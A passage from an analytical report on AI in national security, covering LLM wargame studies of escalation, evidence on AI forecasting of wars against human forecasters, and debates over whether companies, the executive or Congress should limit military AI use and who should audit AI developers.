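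The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did. Three models from one company are too few to show a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model is a better stand-in for people. The last two columns also need careful reading, because the researchers classed most second-move options as aggressive, including deterrence and gathering foreign intelligence, and they admit that this classification is subjective. The human figure of 65 per cent therefore does not mean that two-thirds of the cautious teams went on to attack anyone.

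The differences are more serious than the totals suggest. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to let the AI weapon choose targets. The president instructed the players to protect American lives, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalation. When the researchers added these instructions to the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese boats, even though the third called for restraint. It may have given more weight to the first two.

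The models were also poor at imitating individuals. Telling them that every member of a team was a strict pacifist, or that every member was an aggressive sociopath, made no statistically significant difference to their decisions. The simulated players rarely disagreed and mostly gave short speeches without engaging with one another, which the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices, which brought the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' but made GPT-4o more aggressive than the experts.

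Analysts often run a wargame to learn how the decision depends on who is playing. A simulation in which pacifists and sociopaths make similar choices is useless for that purpose, even if its average choice looks right. Newer models can probably play a character better, and giving each player a separate model might help, but someone would have to compare both approaches with human players.

The sample size differs between versions of the study. The version that Lamparth and colleagues published in the proceedings of a 2024 conference had 107 experts in 21 teams and did not include GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 matched those experts on 13 actions and GPT-4 on 8. Doubling the number of experts raised both figures. This makes the overlap somewhat more credible, because a larger sample should have revealed more differences if the smaller one had merely hidden them. The experts still leaned towards an American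 view of the crisis, and the study cannot show whether a model would match Chinese officials.

### The dispute over what the games are for

Panda and Reddie think we can learn only about models from games between models, and they call it a category error to treat wargaming as a search for the best strategy. They suggest that models escalate because the literature they are trained on contains many more examples of escalation than of restraint. The classic books on nuclear strategy, by writers such as Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, are about threats and resolve, and far less has been written about de-escalating a war or living with defeat. They propose, only partly as a joke, that strategists write more about restraint because future models will be trained on it.

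That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Competing models probably learn from much the same books, yet GPT-5.2 was passive for dozens of turns and the models in the August benchmark nearly always avoided nuclear use. Later training, the prompt and the scoring evidently matter as well. Panda and Reddie also seem to reverse Payne's theory about human feedback. They say it explains how this training makes models eager to escalate, whereas Payne thinks the training made GPT-5.2 restrained until the pressure became too great.

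Payne and his critics agree more than the headlines suggest. He writes that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions, and that his method is useful only if researchers calibrate it against human reasoning. He gives three reasons for using it. Models can play thousands of games, which would be far too expensive with people. Their play may suggest new ideas about deterrence, as Schelling's simplified examples did when there was no real nuclear war to study. And governments already use AI in military analysis, so they need to know how it behaves under pressure.

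The third part is the strongest because it is about the models themselves, and a game between models is the right evidence for that. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) is similarly modest. It uses models to study how artificial players respond to conditions that matter in theories of war, and does not claim that they mirror human leaders. The first part depends on the calibration that Payne calls for but did not do. He says that Claude's management of escalation resembles sophisticated human behaviour, but no humans played his game.

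Leo Keay, a guest contributor to the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, argues in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* that abstract contests like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. He objects to the scenarios, not the method. His own simulations cover a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a war between the United States, China and Russia in 2035. He gives the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from earlier wargames, has it weigh escalation against restraint, and runs the process hundreds of times.

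Keay found that nuclear use usually began when a country was about to lose a campaign, well before its survival was at stake. It tended to stay limited and rarely brought a clear victory. Exercises with human players pointed to the same threshold, but Keay had already given the model insights from wargames, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. Payne's models also used limited strikes far more often than all-out war, so Keay's results are more reassuring than Payne's mainly in tone. Keay's article gives no rates, so a proper comparison isn't possible.

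Keay says that he aims to explore crises, not predict them, and that AI can map many more routes through a crisis than a human staff could. This is a reasonable use of AI, because a planner can benefit from finding one overlooked way for a war to spread even if the model is wrong about how often each outcome occurs. But Keay goes beyond exploration when he says where nuclear use "tends to appear". A tendency in the simulation matters to policy only if the real world shares it. Panda and Reddie prefer to use AI as an assistant to human players, which avoids this problem but gives up the hundreds of extra runs.

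### Which claims the experiments reach

Lamparth and colleagues directly test one of the four claims about simulating conflict, that models decide as humans would. They tested three old models in one crisis and found that the models' decisions partly matched those of humans. Payne's transcripts offer some support for the claim of plausible play, since they contain arguments about credibility and resolve in terms that any student of strategy would recognise. But he judged them himself, knowing that machines had written them. His win rates bear on the claim of better strategy only by showing that one model beat another under his rules. No human expert played in his games, and he did not test the models' plans outside them.

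The benchmarks measure what a model tends to recommend and how consistently it does so. A government choosing a supplier may find that information more useful than any of the four claims.

The claim about prediction remains untested, since none of these studies compares a simulated crisis with a real one that followed. Researchers making this comparison would need to define a match beforehand, because hundreds of simulated runs will nearly always include one that resembles whatever happened.

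## Tests of AI forecasts of political events and conflict

Forecasts of real events are easier to check than simulated crises because the outcome eventually becomes known. By late 2026, the best AI systems had roughly caught up with expert human forecasters on general questions about the next few months. There is much less evidence about forecasts of wars, and much of it comes from older models that did badly.

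### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 per cent scores 0.25.

When an event is rare, a forecaster can get a good (low) score without knowing where it is more likely to happen. Suppose that war breaks out in 1 per cent of country-years (one country observed for one year) and a forecaster always says 1 per cent. The squared error is 0.0001 in a peaceful year and 0.9801 in a year when war breaks out, so the average is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9801 = 0.0099. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters,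 the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 on a general set of questions. The forecaster who always says 1 per cent scores far better, despite giving Switzerland and Sudan the same probability of war.

A forecaster is perfectly calibrated if events given a 1 per cent chance happen 1 per cent of the time, events given a 70 per cent chance happen 70 per cent of the time, and so on. Someone who always forecasts the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, meets this standard, but a useful forecaster must also give higher probabilities to the events that do happen. The simplest check is to compare the forecaster's Brier score with the score from always forecasting the base rate, which is p × (1 − p) for a base rate of p.

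### Why past wars make poor tests

Past wars are convenient for testing AI forecasts because the outcomes are already known. But the training data of a model trained in 2025 includes accounts of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so if the model gives the invasion a high probability "as of January 2022", it may only be reproducing what was in that data. Instructing the model to ignore the outcome doesn't solve the problem. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tests by the forecasting website Metaculus, cites research that found a 52 per cent gap in Brier scores when researchers told models to pretend they did not know the outcome.

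Answers can also leak in through web searches, because search engines sometimes misdate articles. The Metaculus review describes one case in which an AI system seemed to beat a human crowd on 177 past questions, scoring 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952 (lower is better). It led only after a statistical correction that was not applied to the crowd, and the result did not hold up on other questions.

Hindsight can affect researchers' choice of questions even when the outcome is not in a model's training data. In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested models on the war with Iran, which began after the models' training data ended. The researchers chose 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, gave the models only news published before each one, and asked 42 questions with checkable answers. On the eve of the war, the models mostly described the crisis as moving towards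 open conflict, though GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave more weight than Claude to the talks in Geneva. Overall, the models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving several governments.

This design removes most of the leakage. But the researchers chose the moments after the war had started, and a test based on one crisis that became a war cannot show how often the models would have predicted wars that never happened. The 42 questions are also closely related, so they provide much less evidence than 42 independent ones would. Li and colleagues say they did not intend the test as a conventional benchmark.

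### Results against human forecasters

The safest way to test AI forecasts is to collect them before anyone knows the answer. The main live comparisons from 2026 are in reports by Metaculus, the Forecasting Research Institute (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*) and Hindustan Times (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*).

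| Test | Date | Questions | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus bot tournament | January–May 2026 | 99 that people and bots both answered | Ten of the site's best forecasters, called Pros | AI team slightly behind, but not by a statistically significant margin |
| ForecastBench | July 2026 | 578 resolved questions for the humans | Superforecasters, who made their forecasts in 2024 | Several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from them |
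| Metaculus Cup | Ended 5 September 2026 | About 50 | Hundreds of entrants, not necessarily the world's best | AI systems came first, second and fifth |

The Metaculus bot tournament is the fairest of the three, because people and machines answered the same questions over the same period. Metaculus combined the forecasts of the ten Pros into one team and those of the best bots into another. On its scale, zero means the teams were equally accurate. The bots scored −1.25 (95 per cent confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), a large improvement on −20.03 a year earlier. Even so, nine of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot.

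ForecastBench is larger but harder to interpret. Software generates its "dataset" questions from sources such as share prices and conflict records, while its "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and more often concern one-off events. The top AI system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, the first AI to do so. On all questions together, a test of whether Cassi's system was less accurate than the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, which means only that the data do not show a difference. The superforecasters still ranked first overall that month, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, a blog post by Lightning Rod, which had its own system in the contest.

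ForecastBench's main weakness is its comparison with human forecasters. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in 2024 and newer AI systems have answered others, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems are being compared with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also accepts that the comparison grows less reliable with time.

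The published scores give some idea of how much the adjustment matters. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench converts adjusted Brier scores into an index on which 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that in April the superforecasters scored 80.3 on market questions and the nearest AI system 75.8. *The copier line* (2026), an analysis of the leaderboard, gives the superforecasters' score in August as 75.6. They had made no new forecasts in between, so later outcomes or changes to the scoring must have lowered it. Some of the AI systems' apparent gain on market questions may therefore come from the fall in the human score. The market score also rests on only 57 resolved questions, which count as much towards the overall result as the other 521. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn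 2026, which should be much more informative.

The Metaculus Cup got the most attention but is the weakest evidence of the three. It has only about 50 questions and involves a good deal of luck, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that over 50 questions a perfect forecaster would lose to a noticeably less accurate rival 24 per cent of the time. With hundreds of entrants, first place depends even more on luck. Three top-five places for AI systems are harder to attribute to luck, though that depends on how many AI systems entered. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a Telling the Future post by a writer who works with the forecasting start-up Preseen, calls such successes "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

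Jeffrey Liang built the Cup-winning system in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Such systems combine language models that anyone can rent with software that searches for evidence and combines several forecasts. General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. If forecasting skill is this cheap, a frontier AI company will find it hard to use it as leverage with a government. One start-up, Mantic, has worked for the British government, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. A rival state could build a system like Mantic's.

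### How much of this concerns security

The results of Metaculus's bot tournament do not show how well AI forecasts wars. Metaculus lists geopolitics, elections and nuclear risks among the tournament's 17 subjects, but it breaks the results down by question format rather than by subject. If the 99 questions that both people and bots answered had been spread evenly, each subject would have had about six, far too few to compare the two groups. Metaculus's examples of typical questions are how many cars Tesla would deliver and whether OpenAI would file for a share sale.

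ForecastBench takes some of its dataset questions from ACLED, a database of political violence, but its leaderboard scores them together with questions about share prices and economic statistics. A system could therefore match the superforecasters overall by forecasting oil prices very well, even if its forecasts of coups were mediocre. The Metaculus Cup also mixed subjects, with questions on a hantavirus outbreak, limits on data centres and the price of Brent crude.

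AI systems probably have some skill on political questions, since these tournaments include many of them and a system that failed them all would struggle to finish near the top. But Li and colleagues found that the models were weaker at political judgement than in other areas, and a good overall score could hide that weakness.

### Forecasting deaths and escalation

Conflict researchers made statistical forecasts long before chatbots existed. The best-known system is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) developed with Uppsala University. It applies machine learning to a large collection of data and produces new forecasts every month for up to three years ahead.

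VIEWS forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine in 2026, 7,700 in Israel and Palestine and 4,300 in Sudan, followed by Pakistan and Nigeria, according to ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026*. Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked that February, was not among the top five. That alone doesn't make the forecast bad, because a country with a low expected toll can still have a small chance of a large war. A 2 per cent chance of a war that kills 20,000 people gives the same expected toll, 400, as an insurgency that is certain to kill 400, though a defence ministry would prepare for them very differently.

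The VIEWS team's 2023/24 prediction challenge asked for a range of possible numbers of conflict deaths, with their probabilities. An earlier VIEWS competition had asked only for the change in the number of deaths. Teams could forecast monthly deaths for whole countries or for small squares on a map (Hegre et al., 2025). Thirteen research teams entered 23 models (PRIO, 2024). They had to submit their forecasts for the twelve months from July 2024 by the end of June (*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models*, 2024), and VIEWS stored them until the outcomes were known. The challenge is a good model for testing AI systems because nobody could drop a failed forecast or choose the questions afterwards.

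The results of even a well-run contest of this kind depend heavily on a few places. Between August 2024 and July 2025, 77 countries had at least one conflict death, but 57,166 of the deaths were in Ukraine, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025). One map square on the border between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda had 8,814. A model can do well on most of the map by predicting that quiet places will stay quiet and that current wars will continue. Outbreaks in peaceful countries are harder to predict, though *Introducing a global dataset on conflict forecasts and news topics* cites earlier work that predicted some of them from the text of news reports.

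Language models have done poorly in the published tests on conflict. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o whether deaths in 22 countries would rise more than 30 per cent above their recent level over the next 30 days. Of the 660 cases, 132 were escalations. Nemkova scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predicted escalations that occurred with the share of actual escalations that were predicted.

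| Forecaster | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Simple statistical model (logistic regression) | 0.402 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | 0.333 |
| Always predicting escalation | 0.333 |

In the seven countries that get the least English-language news coverage for the amount of violence they suffer, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases. In the four with the most coverage, GPT-4o never predicted escalation, so it missed all five that occurred, including the one in Israel in October 2023. Both models seem to have based their predictions on countries' reputations, which don't help predict whether violence in a country like Somalia will get worse from one month to the next.

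However, the comparison favored the statistical model, which had recent figures on deaths and attacks, while the language models had only the name of the country and the dates. When Nemkova gave the language models three months of event counts, which was still less information than the statistical model had, their overall scores fell further, to 0.252 for Llama and 0.168 for GPT-4o. Both language models are also old, and neither had the search tools that tournament systems use.

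A second study, *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (Nemkova and Indukuri, 2026), gave Llama much more information. It supplied conflict statistics, economic indicators and the output of two other forecasting models for 310 cases in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine. The study compared a single forecast with five methods of making the model reconsider. The best method raised the F1 score from 0.278 to 0.379 and the share of escalations caught from 39 to 68 per cent.

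Deaths escalated in 21 per cent of the cases, so forecasting a 21 per cent chance of escalation every time would score 0.21 × 0.79, or about 0.166. All six versions of the model scored 0.165 or 0.166, even after the researchers had recalibrated its stated confidence. That confidence evidently contained almost no useful information about which cases would escalate. Always predicting escalation would have earned an F1 of about 0.35, better than five of the six versions and within the margin of error of the sixth.

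Extra information sometimes improves forecasts. In *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025), retrieved data cut GPT-4's average error in forecasting monthly deaths from 218 to 94 in Israel and from 176 to 97 in Iran. It made no difference for Ethiopia and increased the error for Somalia from 326 to 363. This fits the idea that these models do better where English-language coverage is plentiful, but five countries are too few to be sure.

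None of this shows that the systems that won tournaments in 2026 would fail at forecasting conflict. Testing that would require entering them in a contest like the VIEWS challenge, against both the statistical models and human specialists.

### When most alarms are false

Suppose an early-warning system catches 90 per cent of wars and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of peaceful years. If the yearly risk of war is 1 per cent, this is what happens over 10,000 country-years:

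| | War | No war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms, about 15 per cent, are right. Peaceful years are so common that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than there are wars. For half the alarms to be right, the system would have to wrongly flag only about 0.9 per cent of peaceful years.

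The system would still be worth having, because an alarm raises the estimated risk from 1 per cent to 15 per cent and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.1 per cent. A foreign ministry could reasonably send a mediator or move its citizens out on a 15 per cent risk. But if a government launched a pre-emptive attack after every alarm, about 85 in 100 of those attacks would be on countries that were not about to fight.

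The Brier score barely distinguishes this system from a constant forecast of 1 per cent. If the system forecasts 15.4 per cent after an alarm and 0.1 per cent otherwise, it scores about 0.0086, only 13 per cent better than the constant forecast's 0.0099. If officials assume that war is certain after an alarm and impossible otherwise, the score is 0.0505, about five times worse than the constant forecast. A supplier who advertises only a Brier score, or only the share of wars predicted, omits what a government most needs to know, which is how often war follows an alarm.

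Real systems have much higher error rates than the example. Calculations from Nemkova's published figures show that the statistical model caught 64 per cent of escalations in the least-covered countries but also wrongly flagged about half of the other months. That many false alarms was tolerable because escalation happened in a quarter of all months in those countries. With the same error rates and a 1 per cent risk, only about one alarm in 80 would be right, which is hardly better than choosing country-years at random.

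### What an AGI-level gain would look like

If AGI transformed conflict forecasting, it should beat top human forecasters on security questions by a clear margin. It would need to do so years in advance and across many different crises, with every forecast recorded before the outcome. No AI system has done this, mostly because nobody has run such a test.

Outbreaks of war are too rare to be the only events in a test. If each of about 190 countries had a 1 per cent risk each year, there would be roughly two outbreaks a year, and it would take decades to tell a system that predicts 90 per cent of them from one that predicts 70 per cent. Organisers would have to add more common events, such as coups, ceasefires, border clashes and mobilisations, and include many crises that might not escalate. Each developer should also name one system in advance. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually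 Said About ForecastBench* quotes a superforecaster who points out that if enough systems enter often enough, one will eventually pass the human score by chance.

Forecasts that look years ahead matter because militaries take years to recruit soldiers and build ships. A 2015 study described in Hindustan Times found that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. A similar improvement would let AI forecast three or four years ahead as well as superforecasters do at 300 days. Metaculus Cup forecasts reach only four months ahead, and a forecaster at Mantic thinks people are still better than AI at forecasting years ahead. In a year-long contest in 2025, the best bot came 9th out of 2,975 entrants, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 419*. The contest's 2027 edition is open to AI systems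 but will have only about 35 questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest*.

Tests that compare AI with human forecasters should let the humans use AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24 to 28 per cent more accurate. A ministry deciding whether to replace its analysts with AI needs to know whether AI alone forecasts better than analysts who use it.

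Governments also need conditional forecasts, such as how likely an attack would be if they sent an aircraft carrier and how likely if they didn't. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones, according to Astral Codex Ten. Experts at the institute think the systems have improved but still trail top superforecasters. Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because the government takes only one of the options and the forecast for the other can't be checked.

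## Who should decide, and who should check the companies

Someone has to decide what a military may do with AI models, however good they become at planning or forecasting. In the United States that could be the company that made the model, the president and his officials, Congress or the courts. The two rulings on Anthropic do not settle who should decide, because they concern only what the government may do to a supplier that refuses a contract clause. Who should check the companies is a separate question, since someone could want elected politicians to decide how an army fights but not want them to be the only people inspecting its suppliers.

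### The case for elected government

Voters can remove a president or senator who permits something they find abhorrent, but they can't remove Amodei. Anthropic's ordinary shareholders would also struggle to remove him because of the founders' special share. OpenAI accepts limits on its own authority, saying that its role is to "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

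A military also needs its tools to keep working in a crisis. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), a directive on AI in the security agencies. According to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, it requires that no supplier be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. A company can accept this requirement and still keep its limits on use. Anthropic told the court that it already had no way to switch off Claude on military networks.

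The last argument is that the military should have a single set of rules. The Pentagon's staff portal offers models from three companies, and an analyst who switches between them will not remember each company's list of forbidden uses.

These are good arguments, but it is unclear who counts as "elected government". The presidential memo NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their models, and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable for how they use AI. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, says the memo does not settle who should set limits on that use: the company, the executive branch through its own reading of "lawful", the courts or Congress. Nguyen thinks Congress should. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, likes the memo's emphasis on a human chain of command but questions whether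 anyone trusts this White House to apply it.

Hegseth and Michael were appointed to their offices, and Congress never voted on the "any lawful use" clause. The argument from legitimacy therefore supports a statute much better than it supports Hegseth's January 2026 order.

### The case for company limits

A developer has usually seen its model fail in ways the customer has not, so it has a strong claim to be heard on reliability, for example on whether Claude is ready to choose targets. But that claim lasts only until someone else tests the model properly. The Pentagon's office for such tests, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, would lose two-thirds of its funding under this year's budget request, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If the government does less of its own testing, it has to rely more on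 the developer's opinion. Even then, knowing how often its model misidentifies a vehicle gives a developer no special insight into how many such mistakes a mission can justify.

Company limits can also cover gaps in the law. NSPM-11 immediately bars unlawful domestic surveillance, which was already illegal, but Amodei worries about surveillance that the law still allows. A contractual ban can protect people until Congress updates the law. However, the same reasoning would let a company with different politics refuse to help defend an ally that most voters want to defend.

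The third argument is that a seller who knows what a buyer plans to do shares some of the blame. Many engineers also do not want to build a system for watching their neighbours. This persuades me that a company may decline to take part, but it does not justify letting the company control what the government does with someone else's product.

A company's refusal is closer to a veto when the government has fewer alternatives. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, which was inconvenient but did not stop the government from setting its own policy. If only one company had a suitable model, its refusal would come close to deciding national policy. Competition between suppliers therefore makes company limits easier to defend, but it also makes them less effective, since the government can buy from a supplier with fewer limits.

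### Contracts, company policies and statutes

| Instrument | Who can change it | Who might notice a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Both parties, by signing an amendment | Officials, or company staff with access to the system | It is often secret, and each supplier's may differ |
| Company usage policy | The company alone | The company, unless the model runs on a closed government network | Competitors need not follow it |
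| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | Inspectors general, courts, committees and whistleblowers | It is slow, and the executive holds most of the evidence |

Contracts are the quickest of the three. OpenAI and the Pentagon amended theirs within days to cover purchased personal data, whereas Congress can take years over a privacy bill. But contract terms tend to reflect what the stronger party wants. Tillipman (2026) points out in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that federal purchasing can impose the kind of licensing that the June executive order disclaims. Officials can also use purchasing to remove the limits a company sets, as NSPM-11 does, and neither requires a vote.

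A company policy is independent of the government but lacks legitimacy and uniformity. A company's leaders can also reverse it, as those of OpenAI and Google did when they dropped earlier bans on military work.

A statute does best on legitimacy and could apply the same rules to every supplier. Congress has a draft. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), with a section on autonomous weapons and military AI. The text, which largely follows a bill from the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, would require the military to:

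- let human operators supervise a system, intervene and take manual control
- keep records of the data and logic behind the choice of targets
- test systems in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt
- collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The draft also forbids using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not forbid using AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban.

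The committee's draft would not give Anthropic its two exclusions. The committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft is also less specific about domestic surveillance than rival proposals from Democratic senators. Anyone who argues for democratic control has to accept that Congress could take the decision away from Hegseth by statute and still reach an answer that Amodei dislikes.

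By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the bill, but the Senate version had only got through committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026). A week later, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was still urging Congress to put strong limits in the final text, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026). It had reason to worry, since committee language can disappear when the two chambers negotiate.

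On 3 December the Pentagon published milestones for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027, although support for it in the defence bill looks uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The military may therefore have a four-star command for autonomous warfare before there is a law on autonomous weapons.

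### What voters and employees have said

AI mattered in the November 2026 midterm elections, but the polling shows little about how voters view its military uses. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The question combined the two subjects, so voters angry about electricity bills could give the same answer as those afraid of autonomous weapons.

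In older surveys, researchers asked about weapons directly. In late 2020 the polling company Ipsos surveyed roughly 19,000 adults in 28 countries. It told them that autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention, then asked how they felt about using such weapons in war. Some 61 per cent were opposed and 21 per cent in favour. But Horowitz had found in survey experiments published in 2016 that Americans became more supportive if other countries were developing the weapons or if using them would protect American troops, and Ipsos mentioned neither condition. Ipsos and Horowitz both asked what people thought of the weapons, not who should set the limits, so neither side can claim public support on that point.

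Employee letters come from people who know the technology, but the signatories are self-selected. In 2018 roughly 4,000 Google employees, about one in twenty of the workforce, signed a letter opposing Project Maven and arguing that the company "should not be in the business of war". In February 2026 hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed another, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands on domestic surveillance and on killing without human oversight. The 2018 letter helped to end Google's Maven contract, but the 2026 letter did not stop either company from signing new agreements with the Pentagon, perhaps because by then a company that refused could lose far more than one contract.

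### How the possible checks compare

The companies also need oversight when no military is involved, because a model that helps attackers or escapes its developer's control can harm a country that never bought it.

| Check | Who can compel what | How a breach might come out | Effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody can enforce it directly | Company staff or an outside auditor tell the board | Leaves power with the companies and the president |
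| Outside audits | Auditors see what the company shows them, unless a law gives them access | Tests, logs and interviews | Spreads knowledge, if auditors are independent |
| Congress | Committees can demand testimony and records, but new duties need a law | Hearings, whistleblowers and incident reports | Gives the president a rival |
| Public ownership | Officials can give orders as owners | Internal inspectors, courts or leaks | Puts the model and its supervisor in the same hands |
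| International agreement | States can press one another but rarely compel | Inspections, intelligence or a report from the other side | Restrains states, but may entrench the leading ones |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the accord's four layers: controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. The heads of Microsoft and AMD, and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon from the accord is significant because they own much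 of the computing capacity that the signatories use.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company that publicly promised an audit and never held one might face a claim for misleading its customers or shareholders. But such a claim would punish only the false promise, so a company could avoid the risk by promising less.

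The signatories met Trump's AI task force on 3 December and set some dates, which CNA (2026) reports from a White House statement:

| Deadline | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for controls that stop models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting that reviews compliance |

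These dates make the accord more useful, because outsiders can at least see whether a company has named an auditor. They will find it harder to judge the auditor's work. Four weeks is not long to choose an auditor, and the companies write the minimum standards themselves. It is also doubtful that the board committees are independent. At Meta, for example, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so he could replace the members of a committee that told him to withdraw a model.

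The task force also has a conflict of interest, because it combines supervision with promotion. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Trump told it to make sure that America stays ahead in "super intelligence", according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The United States has combined these roles before. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission both developed nuclear power and regulated its safety, until Congress split the two jobs in 1974 because critics thought that developing nuclear power had weakened the commission's safety regulation. Clayton has a third interest because his agencies also want to use the models.

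The public knows even less about the government's own testing rules. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to release it, arguing that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews as well as the companies. Some technical details may need to stay secret, but there is little reason to withhold the rules for how long a review may take or how a company can contest the result. Without those rules, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat favoured and disliked companies alike.

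Just Security criticised the June order for relying on alliances with "self-interested private sector elites". That description fits the accord fairly well, because companies gain a say in their own rules, the president gains their cooperation, and neither has an obvious reason to report the other's failings.

### Outside auditors

Auditors can check a company only if they have access, a standard to test against and freedom to report bad news. In a review of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says that the duties the proposal lists have to be introduced in sequence, and that OpenAI has not stated their prerequisites. Third-party audits are among the requirements that depend on those prerequisites. Until there is an agreed way to measure a dangerous ability, an auditor can only check whether the company has kept its own promises.

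Another problem is that AI companies hire and pay their own auditors, and an auditor who relies on five or six rich clients will hesitate to embarrass one of them. Companies also hire and pay their financial auditors, but Congress created a public board to inspect those auditors in 2002, after the Enron scandal, and there is no equivalent for AI.

Anthropic's draft federal bill, shared privately with members of Congress, deals with part of this. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report within 72 hours any imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, but would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious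 injury to more than 50 people. No other agency could suspend a model.

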